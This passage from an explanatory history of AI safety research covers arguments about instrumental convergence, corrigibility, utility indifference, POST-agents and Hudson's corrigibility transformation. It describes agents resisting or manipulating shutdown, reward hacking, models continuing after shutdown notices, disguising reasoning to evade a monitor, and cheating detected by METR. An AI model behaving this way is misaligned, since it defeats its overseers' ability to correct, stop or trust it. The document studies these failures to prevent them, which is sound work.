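Thorstad objects to the assumption that all these objectives are equally likely. For example, someone who comes across somebody else's pet albino snake, unattended, has never been in this situation but has learned enough about property to leave the snake alone, even though they could also kill it or use it to scare children. On Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, an artificial agent would leave the snake alone at most half the time, and less often with each further option. Thorstad argues that current AI models do much better than that because they learn general concepts, such as theft, and apply them to new situations.

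This is a strong objection to the assumption, but it doesn't rule out a weaker worry. If training contains few shutdown requests, an agent may learn the wrong lesson, for instance that it should always finish the task. In some tests since 2025, language models have kept working after a shutdown notice. Thorstad himself is sympathetic to giving agents more experience of shutdown requests during training.

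Suppose nine training runs in ten produce an agent that accepts shutdown, and the tenth produces one that ranks shutdown and its alternatives at random. With three alternatives, 7.5 percent of all the agents would avoid shutdown, and with 99 alternatives, 9.9 percent would. When training usually works, this share depends much more on how often training fails than on the number of alternatives, and the theorems don't give the failure rate. An operator might still find one resistant agent in ten alarming.

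### Worth having and worth pursuing

*Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares AI systems to drivers, who have many destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks such comparisons conflate the claim that something is useful to have with the claim that it is worth pursuing. He argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that the first can be true without the second. A billion dollars would help him with his aims, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he values the money less than the time it would take and would probably fail. Bostrom uses the word "implying" in his definition to move from the first claim to the second.

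Gallow tests the second claim under assumptions that favour Bostrom. He grants that a superintelligent agent has desires and that they are a random sample from all possible desires, although he suspects that training would make a desire to do the intended task more likely. He represents desires as a function that assigns a number to every way the world might turn out. He then asks whether an agent that maximizes expected utility has more than a 1/*n* chance of choosing a particular one of its *n* options.

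Gallow finds that the agent is biased towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards options that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. For example, an agent whose only desire is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would act irrationally if it stopped to gather resources first. The first and third biases can conflict, because an action that opens up many choices usually makes the outcome less predictable. Gallow told a commenter that he had no idea which of the two would be stronger in the commenter's example.

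The bias towards keeping one's desires matches Bostrom's view, but it is also disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that abandoning a goal doesn't make an agent fail at any goal it has, because it no longer has the abandoned one. Omohundro's argument, however, concerns the moment before the change. An agent that loves books and foresees that a modification would make it burn them can judge that future by the goal it still has.

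A defender of convergence can answer that Gallow compares the wrong things when he discusses survival. Suppose an agent has 100 complete plans, and only one begins with accepting shutdown. Even if that plan is as likely to be best as any other, the best plan probably begins with staying on, because the other 99 do. This is the same reasoning as in the toy case, and an instance of Gallow's own bias towards keeping choices open. He accepts that this bias may favour survival in particular decisions, but denies that it is the same as a bias towards survival.

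The two sides differ mainly over how many outcomes shutdown should count as. Turner and colleagues represent it as a single state with a single reward. That suits the chess robot, which wins no games while it is off. But the courier agent's objective concerns parcels, which keep moving, well or badly, after someone suspends the agent. If shutdown has 99 versions, depending on what happens afterwards, and there are also 99 ways of staying on, an agent with random rewards will prefer some version of shutdown in half the draws. However, staying on usually lets the agent influence which future comes about, which it can't do once it is off. The argument that agents will resist shutdown is therefore strongest when the agent expects to do the job much better than whoever would take over from it.

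### Agents with more than one goal

Thorstad raises another objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Money would help him reach many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Likewise, survival may help an agent reach one of its goals but conflict with others, such as respecting what people want. To predict what the agent will do, we need to know all its goals and how much weight it gives each.

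The courier agent, for example, scored 100 for an uninterrupted day, 40 if the dispatcher suspended it and 95 if it made the suspension ineffective. If it also counts overriding the dispatcher as a loss of 60 points, resisting brings only 35. That is worse than certain suspension, so the agent never resists. If the loss is only 20 points, resisting brings 75, and the agent resists whenever it thinks the chance of suspension is above about 42 percent. With these scores, any loss above 55 points prevents resistance altogether.

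The weights have to increase with the stakes, though. If the day's deliveries are worth ten times as much, so that the scores are 1,000 and 400, a loss of 60 points is no longer enough. If blocking the suspension still loses the agent another five points, it will resist once it thinks suspension is more than about 11 percent likely. Thorstad describes a danger of this kind as "rapid swamping", in which an agent values some goal so strongly that achieving it outweighs the harm of disempowering people. He also considers the alternative, that an agent gives that harm far too little weight to begin with.

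He thinks defenders of the catastrophic version of the argument haven't shown, as they must, that training will produce agents with one fault or the other. Agents commonly pursue some power, but the claim that they will pursue enough to permanently disempower humanity is much stronger, and such a catastrophe would set back many goals. An agent with even moderate regard for people should also become more willing to stop as the harm it expects to do them grows, which a fixed loss of 60 points doesn't capture.

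Researchers have seen training go wrong on a small scale. Thorstad cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. He replies that this was a very simple system and that language models understand instructions far better. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that the model understands what is wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence of what an agent would do in the middle of a long task. Bostrom's first thesis was that understanding a value doesn't guarantee acting on it.

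Omohundro's reasoning about the chess robot still holds as a conditional claim despite these objections. An agent has a reason to resist shutdown if its objective reaches into the future, it can recognize a coming shutdown and do something about it, and it expects to achieve more by running than others would without it. It will act on that reason unless the drawbacks of resisting or something else it values outweigh it. This answers the objection that a machine has no interest in continuing unless somebody builds one in. It doesn't show that nearly all capable agents will resist, and the 99 percent figure from the toy case doesn't estimate how many will. Omohundro acknowledged from the start that designers could counteract the drives, but he did not explain how to give an agent a regard for its operators that would persist as the stakes rose.

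## From a sceptical expert panel in 2009 to a research agenda in 2015

In 2008, the year Omohundro's argument appeared in print, a leading scientific society for AI researchers began a study of fears about intelligent machines. The study's panel doubted that people would lose control of them on a large scale. In January 2015 both chairs of the panel signed an open letter calling for research to make sure AI systems do what people want. A companion paper to the letter used Omohundro's argument to explain why control needed research.

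### The AAAI panel

The society was the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned the study and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Horvitz explained to The New York Times, in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), that his profession would have to make a statement sooner or later, "given the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines.

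AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, including the two chairs. Two of the members, Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, later became well known for doubting the danger. The panel talked by email and phone for several months, and 19 members then met for two days in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering, and the chairs wanted to recall that example of scientists taking responsibility for their work.

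Horvitz and Selman (2009) described the panel's three subgroups in an interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The first, on "pace, concerns, control", examined popular hopes and fears about the distant future. The second dealt with nearer problems, such as privacy, criminal uses of AI, and how machines and people could hand tasks to each other smoothly. The third considered ethical and legal questions, such as who is liable when an autonomous system causes unforeseen harm.

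The subgroup on control reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. It suggested telling people outside the field that such radical outcomes were unlikely, and turning their attention to shorter-term challenges. But it also saw value in more research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviour of complex computer systems, to "minimize unexpected outcomes". These recommendations are compatible, since a program can behave in ways its users don't expect without escaping their control.

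### The reasons the panel gave

The subgroup wanted scientists to share "the rationale for the overall comfort" they felt, but the interim report doesn't give that rationale. The chairs noted that the panel had not yet issued its final report. Six years later, a paper that both chairs commented on still cited only the interim report.

The chairs came closest to giving a reason for the panel's scepticism when they compared their meeting with the biologists' meeting in 1975. The biologists had met during a moratorium on some of their own experiments, after a rapid series of discoveries. AI researchers, by contrast, openly described progress in their field as "somewhat disappointing in its pace". Slow progress is a reason to expect a long wait for highly capable machines, but it gives little basis for judging whether people could control such machines once they existed, which is what Wiener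 and Omohundro had asked. The panel's members may have discussed better reasons in private, but outsiders could not assess them.

The panel was also less united than its report suggests. Asked by email whether anyone had begun to share the rationale, David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, replied that many people had supported the wording. But he personally would not rule out "an AI chain reaction" within a few decades, and said he was trying his hardest to bring one about. He was more open to the possibility of an intelligence explosion than his subgroup was, though he did not say that people would lose control of it. Horvitz said in an interview that he had mixed feelings too, but he doubted that a virtual receptionist like the one he was building could lead to something that takes over the world. He compared the idea to expecting a kite to evolve into a 747.

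A private email and a remark in an interview don't show what the other members thought. But they make it hard to treat the panel's scepticism as a settled expert finding, because the report contains no vote, probabilities or testable argument.

### The open letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit in Boston, held a three-day conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico at the start of January 2015. On 11 January, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, reported that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed an open letter. By the end of the year, the letter had over 8,600 signatures.

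*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the letter on the Future of Life Institute's website, said that AI research was progressing steadily and that its effect on society would probably grow. The signatories recommended more research on making capable systems robust and beneficial, by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not mention superintelligence or loss of control.

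People who disagreed about the danger could therefore sign the same text. Bostrom and Omohundro did, and so did Etzioni. Eight members of the 2009 panel are on the list of prominent signatories, including Horvitz, Selman and Thomas Dietterich, who was by then AAAI's president. Ng is not on that list. A signature shows that someone thought the research worthwhile, but not that they expected people to lose control of AI. Panel members could have signed without changing their minds, since they had already called for research on verifying how systems behave. The clearest difference from 2009 is that the letter does not advise reassuring the public.

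### Verification, validity, security and control

The companion paper, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), was more specific. Stuart Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook, Daniel Dewey worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the physicist Max Tegmark was president of the Future of Life Institute. The paper discussed economics, law and ethics as well as computer science, and grouped the computer science under four headings according to how a system might fail.

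Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?"). The agenda's example was seL4, the core of an operating system, which engineers had checked mathematically against a precise description of what it should do. Such a proof shows that the system's behaviour will meet certain requirements if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. Unlike an operating system, which runs on a machine its designers know completely, a robot acts in a world its designers know only in part, so an assumption may be false even though the proof is correct.

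Validity concerns whether the requirements themselves are right ("Did I build the right system?"). A robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible can repeatedly dump the contents of its container on the floor and clean them up again. Proving that it maximizes the dirt it collects would not help, because that is the wrong goal. This is Wiener's problem of the purpose put into the machine. Russell and colleagues pointed out that nobody can formally verify that a specification is desirable, because "desirable" has no formal definition.

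Security means preventing unauthorized people from manipulating a system, for example by using machine learning to detect intruders on a network. Russell and colleagues also wanted longer-term research on "containers" for AI systems that might behave badly. Defenders would then have to deal with attacks from inside the system as well as outside.

People need control if everything else has failed ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"). The near-term example was an automated car that hands the driving back to a person. Its designers have to work out when it should do so and which decisions most need human judgment. For the long term, Russell and colleagues accepted Omohundro's and Bostrom's reasoning that a system choosing the best actions for its task would avoid being deactivated or given a different task. They asked for work on corrigible systems, which would not do this. Other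 researchers described such systems in a separate paper that year. Russell and colleagues also wanted secure places to test systems of different capabilities, experiments on simple systems that tend to avoid deactivation or a change of task, and a better understanding of when gathering resources is an agent's best strategy.

One of their suggestions was to study agents that heavily discount the future. Suppose, with invented numbers, that gathering extra resources loses an agent ten points today but gains it five on every later day. If each day counts for 90 percent as much as the day before, the later gains are worth 45 points today, and the agent gathers the resources. If each day counts for only half as much, they are worth five points, and it doesn't. But the second agent also gives almost no weight to damage its actions will cause next month.

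Russell and colleagues argued that a non-negligible probability of machines surpassing people was enough to justify a modest investment in research, just as people insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen. They did not try to show that machines would surpass people soon. They also noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This example is a good reason to distrust confident dismissals, although confident predictions of success have failed too.

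They called their paper a natural continuation of the AAAI panel's work and quoted the subgroup on control at length. They kept the subgroup's doubt about an intelligence explosion, but an ellipsis removed part of the same sentence, including the doubt about "large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems", the finding most relevant to this part of the paper. Horvitz and Selman had both given feedback on the draft, so they may not have minded. But a reader of the quotation would still think the panel had been less sceptical than it was.

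### What changed between 2009 and 2015

The most obvious change was the pace of progress. AI researchers who had called it disappointing in 2009 wrote in 2015 of "remarkable successes" in recognizing speech, classifying images and translating languages. Much of this progress came from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. The signatories explicitly said that progress made the research timely, but they did not name deep learning or any particular result. Thousands of people signed the text, so it cannot show what persuaded any one of them.

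Russell and colleagues cited Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* on control, containers, goals with a limited scope and agents that tamper with their own reward. The book clearly influenced what the agenda contained. It may also have persuaded people to sign the letter, but the citations don't establish that. Horvitz had returned to the subject before the Puerto Rico meeting. In a 2014 framing document for a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford, he listed loss of control as a topic and asked whether such "dystopic outcomes" were possible.

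The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) named three results of the conference: worldwide attention to the letter, the document on research priorities, and a $10 million donation from Elon Musk. This is the organizers' account, but Russell and colleagues confirmed that people at the conference had contributed to their draft of the priorities document.

Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, wrote for the institute that seeing so many AI researchers agree had moved Musk to fund the programme. She quoted him as saying that "leading AI researchers" thought AI safety important and that he agreed with them. This account comes from the organization that received the money. Musk was already an adviser to CSER when he signed the letter, so the letter may have influenced when and how much he gave, rather than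 convinced him that there was a problem.

### The first grants

The institute invited proposals for about $6 million of Musk's donation. About 300 researchers and groups asked for a total of $105 million. The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that had followed the process closely, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. On 1 July 2015 the institute announced awards worth about $7 million to 37 teams.

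| Recipient | Project | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning | $342,727 |
| Benja Fallenstein, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests | $250,000 |
| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation | $200,000 |
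| Heather Roff, Denver | Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control | $136,918 |
| Michael Webb, Stanford | Optimal Transition to the AI Economy | $76,318 |
| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | Counterfactual Human Oversight | $50,000 |

The largest grant went to a joint centre of the Oxford and Cambridge institutes. Five members of the 2009 panel together received nearly 12 percent of the total. Dietterich, David Parkes, Manuela Veloso and Michael Wellman got $200,000 each, and Selman got $24,950. No project had "shutdown" in its title. Dietterich proposed to study how a learning system can detect a situation its designers never anticipated and act cautiously. Veloso's project was about machines that explain their decisions. Both projects would help people see what a system is doing, and neither depended on belief in an intelligence explosion.

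Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) praised the proposals but expressed reservations. Applicants had learned that cheaper projects were more likely to succeed, and some strong proposals from leading institutions were withdrawn between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why some of the newest topics, such as deep learning, were under-represented. The programme may therefore have spent relatively little on the technique behind much of the recent progress. Open Philanthropy also thought the greatest risk was that the research would not be useful. This weakens the comparison with home insurance, which pays out when the house burns down, because research may produce nothing that helps.

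### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had helped Open Philanthropy review the applications. In June 2016 he and five other researchers, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of problems that machine-learning researchers could start working on at once. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They thought that discussions of superintelligent agents could become needlessly speculative and imprecise, and that researchers could study accidents productively without invoking such extreme cases.

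They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, and its objective doesn't mention vases.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns reward for seeing no messes, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and people have time to check only a few of its decisions.
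- **Safe exploration:** the robot tries out ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** the robot learned its job in a factory, and uses cleaning materials from there that damage an office.

Side effects and reward hacking arise because the designers specified the wrong objective. Oversight is a problem when people can judge the results but it is impractical to do so often. The other two problems concern failures that occur while a system is learning or in settings its training hasn't prepared it for.

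Amodei and colleagues suggested experiments for each problem. To study oversight, for example, they proposed giving a learning agent its reward in only 10 percent of training episodes, chosen at random, and checking whether it could learn nearly as quickly as if it were rewarded in every episode. The agent would have to find more easily obtained signals that predict the reward, and learn when to trust them. A researcher could run this experiment on a simulated pendulum without holding any view about superintelligence.

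They conceded that developers of simple systems can often correct such failures without much harm, much as Samuel could have changed a wrong sign in his checkers program. They expected the failures to become more serious as agents became more autonomous and acted over longer periods. The cheating that METR detected in GPT-5.6 Sol is a recent example of something close to reward hacking.

The letter influenced the paper less than the order of events suggests. Amodei and colleagues listed the letter and the research priorities among related efforts, but credited informal writings by two of their co-authors, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, with inspiring parts of the paper. However, the paper also acknowledges that the grant programme had supported Christiano's work, so at least some of Musk's money contributed to the paper.

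### Which of the five problems concern control

Scalable oversight is the most directly relevant, because people can't correct mistakes they can't see. Work on distributional shift can help in the same way if it produces systems that recognize when they are performing badly and ask a person for help. Safe exploration raises Wiener's problem of time. An agent could ask before it does anything risky, but Amodei and colleagues warned that it may need to act too often, or too fast, for people to judge each action.

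Reward hacking becomes a control problem when an agent's reward depends on what people do. The cleaning robot might hide whenever someone is around, so that nobody can point out new messes. If a person's judgment determines the reward, an agent could have a reason to coerce or harm that person. Amodei and colleagues thought this form of reward hacking especially hard to avoid.

An obvious way to prevent side effects, such as broken vases, could make a robot resist people. Suppose the designers of an office robot deduct a point for every object that is no longer in its original place. If a worker clears eight cups from the desks, the robot loses eight points, so it has a reason to stop her if getting in her way loses it only two. The designers can avoid this by comparing the office with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. The cups would have moved anyway, so the robot now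 loses points for stopping her. This works less well when she tries to switch the robot off because of something it is doing. If it had stood still, she would have left it alone, so being switched off could still count as a change to avoid.

None of the five problems is about making a system accept being stopped. Amodei and colleagues mentioned shutdown only briefly, as "an interesting problem in its own right", while discussing remedies for side effects. That was reasonable for a paper about experiments that researchers could run in 2016, when learning agents mostly played video games. It also meant that researchers could make progress on all five problems without testing Omohundro's claim.

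Other researchers kept using the list but also found it incomplete. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the problems to real cases and looked for aspects that such frameworks don't adequately address. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) presented the five problems alongside a 2022 list that also covers monitoring AI systems and the safety of the wider setting in which people use them. A 2018 scheme by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, described in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), gave control its own category. They called it "assurance", and it includes whether people can understand how an agent chooses its actions and whether they can turn it off easily and safely.

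## The corrigibility paper of 2015 and the shutdown problem

Amodei and colleagues left the problem of making a system accept shutdown to others. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already worked on it in *Corrigibility* (2015), starting from Omohundro's argument that most goals give an agent a reason to resist correction. They tried several designs for a capable agent without that reason, and none fully worked.

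Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, and Stuart Armstrong at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2014) announced their work in October 2014, and they presented it at a workshop in Austin the following January. They set four minimum requirements for a corrigible agent. It must:

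- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tend to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break, or at least report the damage;
- preserve people's ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

An agent can have a working off-switch and still fail these requirements. A courier agent would fail if it stopped whenever the dispatcher suspended it but hid the undelivered farm parcels from her, or if it handed its planning to a new program that ignored her.

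Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no reason to resist shutdown. They thought it generally unsatisfactory to penalize an agent for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button, because an agent that still gains from misleading its programmers has a reason to look for methods that the penalty doesn't cover. They compared such penalties to building a cooling device into a toaster that burns the bread.

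They also doubted that making the agent uncertain about its goal would be enough. Other researchers developed that idea in 2016. Suppose the agent has to maximize people's inner satisfaction and learns from them what satisfies them. It would find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

### Making shutdown worth as much as continuing

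Soares and colleagues used an agent with a shutdown button as a test case. Shutdown is a crude form of correction but simple enough to analyse mathematically, though they did not expect engineers to fit real agents with such buttons. In their model the agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent should shut down if they press the button and otherwise pursue its normal goal. It should have no reason to prevent or cause the button press, and it should build other systems only if they also obey shutdown commands.

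Suppose that the agent scores 10 points if it continues and 1 point if it is shut down. The programmers will press the shutdown button with probability 0.3, and disabling the button takes 1 point off the agent's score. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected score is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3. If it disables the button, it scores 10 − 1 = 9, so it disables the button.

The designers could make shutdown more valuable, but they might overshoot. If shutdown is worth 21 points to the agent, leaving the button alone yields 13.3, while giving up a point to get it pressed yields 20. Soares and colleagues considered this potentially very dangerous. An agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately cause harm so that the programmers press it.

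In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) had proposed a way to find the right value. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. To prevent this, a very intelligent AI would only have to take control of the detonator or the person first. It would have no reason to do so if it were indifferent to the explosion.

Utility indifference achieves this with a correction term, which the agent receives only if someone presses the button. For each action *a*, the correction is

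*f*(*a*) = (expected value of continuing after *a*) − (expected value of shutdown after *a*).

In the example, the correction is 10 − 1 = 9, which raises the value of shutdown to 10. Leaving the button alone now yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10, and disabling it still yields 9, so the agent leaves it alone. The agent also has no reason to give up a point to get the button pressed.

The correction has to change with the agent's prospects. If the agent wins a lottery and continuing becomes worth 50, it again has reason to avoid a shutdown worth 10, so the correction must rise to 49. Soares and colleagues proved that an agent with the right correction will shut down when the programmers press the button, and won't accept any loss in its normal goal to change the chance that they press it.

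### What the correction fails to protect

Before anyone presses the button, such an agent behaves exactly like one that believes nobody ever will. This prevents it from trying to cause or stop a press, but it also means the agent gives no weight to what would happen in a shutdown.

Soares and colleagues described an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that, if no one presses the shutdown button, the project is worth 9.9 with software that obeys a stop command and 10 with software that ignores it. If someone does press the button, the obedient machines stop safely, which is worth 1, while the others keep running, which is worth −1,000. The correction makes up the difference, adding 8.9 in the first case and 1,010 in the second. The agent therefore still values the obedient software at 9.9 and the dangerous software at 10, so it chooses the dangerous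 software, and would do so however harmful a failed shutdown was.

The agent therefore won't accept even a tiny loss to preserve its own shutdown behaviour or pass it on to its successors. For the same reason, it has no incentive to keep the button working. If the button broke, the agent wouldn't spend even a minute repairing it, because it could use that minute to pursue its goals.

The correction also gives the agent a reason to press the button at the wrong time. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so continuing would be worth 10, and the correction would make shutdown worth 10 as well. So the agent builds the arm, even though it has no effect on the coin. An agent that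 can't reach its button might instead commit itself to doing damage whenever it has bad luck, so that people shut it down.

Soares and colleagues thought a different way of calculating the correction might solve the coin problem. They found the neglect of successors harder to fix, because the correction works by compensating the agent for anything it loses in a shutdown. They also could not say how much effort an agent should put into preserving its shutdown behaviour. If it had to preserve that behaviour above all else, it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

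Even the meaning of "shut down" is unclear once an agent acts in the world. An agent constructing a building may endanger people nearby if it stops controlling its cranes at once, but if it first takes down the unfinished building, part of it must keep running for days. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was wide open and that a solution might have to abandon utility maximization.

### Thornley's three theorems

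The problem might have been specific to these formulas. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) tried to identify which assumptions cause it, and proved three theorems that cover a wider class of agents than the 2015 results.

Thornley's first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. He assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers a higher chance of an outcome it likes better, and doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, except for what results. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably try to cause one if it prefers what happens after a press.

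The agent would be safe if it had no preference either way, but the second theorem suggests that a useful agent will rarely be in that position. In Thornley's example, an agent can have a short life or a long one and discover from zero to five facts in either. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the lengths are equal. If it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with three, it must prefer a long life with four facts to the short one with three. It can be indifferent about at most six of the 36 possible pairs of a short life and a long one.

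This result depends on the agent's preferences being complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or values them exactly equally. A slight improvement to either option breaks an exact tie.

The third theorem also considers the agent's patience. An agent that would rather discover 101 facts in the next period than 50 in this one is reasonably patient. If it considers shutdown no better than a period without discoveries, it will also give up the 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. A more patient agent will sacrifice more to prevent shutdown. Designers could make the agent impatient, as the research agenda of 2015 had suggested, but that would make it less useful.

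These results hold only under certain conditions, so they don't show that the shutdown problem is insoluble. A safe agent must violate at least one of the conditions, and Thornley uses them as a guide to where a solution might be found. Armstrong's correction does so by making the value of an outcome depend on which other options the agent has.

### Preferences only between lives of equal length

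Thornley's own solution, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), drops completeness. The paper proposes training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent should prefer some lives to others of the same length, but have no preference between lives of different lengths. Thornley uses "preference" to mean only that the agent always chooses one option over the other, and "lack of preference" to mean that it chooses at random.

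He compares this to choosing ice cream. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and still have none when the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Their lack of preference is not an exact tie, so a small improvement doesn't break it. No improvement, however large, would break a POST-agent's lack of preference.

Suppose an agent makes paperclips and may run for one hour or two. If it leaves its shutdown button alone, it makes 5 clips in one hour or 10 in two. Disabling the button takes time, which reduces these totals to 4 and 9, but it guarantees that the agent runs for two hours. If people would otherwise shut it down after one hour with probability 0.3, an ordinary agent expects 8.5 clips from leaving the button alone and 9 from disabling it, so it disables the button. A POST-agent compares only runs of the same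 length, 5 clips with 4 and 10 with 9, so it leaves the button alone.

Thornley proves that POST, together with some further conditions, makes an agent act as if it were certain that it couldn't affect its chances of shutdown. This holds even if the agent has the wrong goal, such as making paperclips. He sees this as the proposal's main advantage. Choosing randomly between lengths is also much simpler to teach than never resisting shutdown, which requires designers to convey what counts as resistance. For instance, the agent may keep users happy so that they don't switch it off, but it may not manipulate them.

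To teach this, the designers lower the agent's reward each time it repeats a length and keep it from remembering its earlier choices, so the best it can do is choose at random. Thornley reports that this worked well when he and his co-authors tried it on simple agents. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) investigated how far such random choice generalizes in learning agents and language models.

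Thorstad describes part of this work, in which an agent moves around a small grid collecting coins and can step on a button that makes the game last longer. Cullen and colleagues measured how evenly the agent chose between game lengths, and what share of the coins available in the chosen length it collected. Agents trained with their reward scored close to the maximum on both measures, so the training can produce the intended pattern. However, these agents had only one way to prolong their game, while a capable agent might also persuade people, hide, or copy itself.

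A more theoretical worry is that an agent with incomplete preferences can lose out in a series of trades, much like Omohundro's traveller who drives in a circle. The agent might therefore complete its preferences and start to care about shutdown. Thornley replies that it can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but engineers only need it to be possible. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, using a model in which a machine assists a person.

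### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, the economist Rubi Hudson (2026) objects that POST can reduce performance and doesn't ensure corrigibility, because the agent treats surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed even when it is very unlikely. If a shutdown command fails once in a million times, an agent that ignores how likely it is to run for any given length of time may use its last moments to prepare for a future it will almost certainly not have.

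Hudson's alternative changes an agent's goal so that it accepts shutdown or any other update to the goal. The designers first give the agent a way to refuse updates that uses no resources, so that it has no reason to spend resources on preventing them in any other way. Then they reward each action with the value it would have under the original goal if the agent refused, whether or not it does refuse, and add a small bonus for accepting. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses an action, so it gains nothing by keeping its goal for later.

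In Hudson's example, an agent heads for a target and passes a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A detour to a button would prevent such requests. With the numbers used above and a bonus of 0.1, the agent's choices are worth:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Make the detour, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Make the detour, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |
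| Go straight to the target, accept shutdown | 7.3 | 10.1 |

Under the original goal, the agent refuses shutdown. If the designers only forbade refusal, it would make the detour. Under the transformed goal, it goes straight to the target and accepts a shutdown request if one comes. It would also gain nothing from the arm in the coin example. Its reward is calculated as if it refused shutdown, so tails would still be worth nothing.

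Hudson claims that the method works for nearly any goal and satisfies all the conditions that Soares and colleagues set for the shutdown button, although it needs an extension to cover new agents. The method works only if interfering with the update channel always leaves the agent at least slightly worse off by its own goal, since otherwise it could do equally well by blocking requests or leaving them alone. The method also gives the agent a way to refuse requests, which is a problem if training fails to instil the transformed goal.

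In grid experiments, agents given standard training resisted updates, while agents trained with the transformation did not. Hudson also tested the transformation on language models by changing only their instructions. The models became much less likely to disguise their written reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down. This is encouraging, but a model following an instruction is weaker evidence than a model trained to have the goal.

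### Agents whose goal is to be shut down

All these designs try to keep the agent from causing its own shutdown. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, instead discusses giving an AI the primary goal of being turned off and a useful task as its secondary goal.

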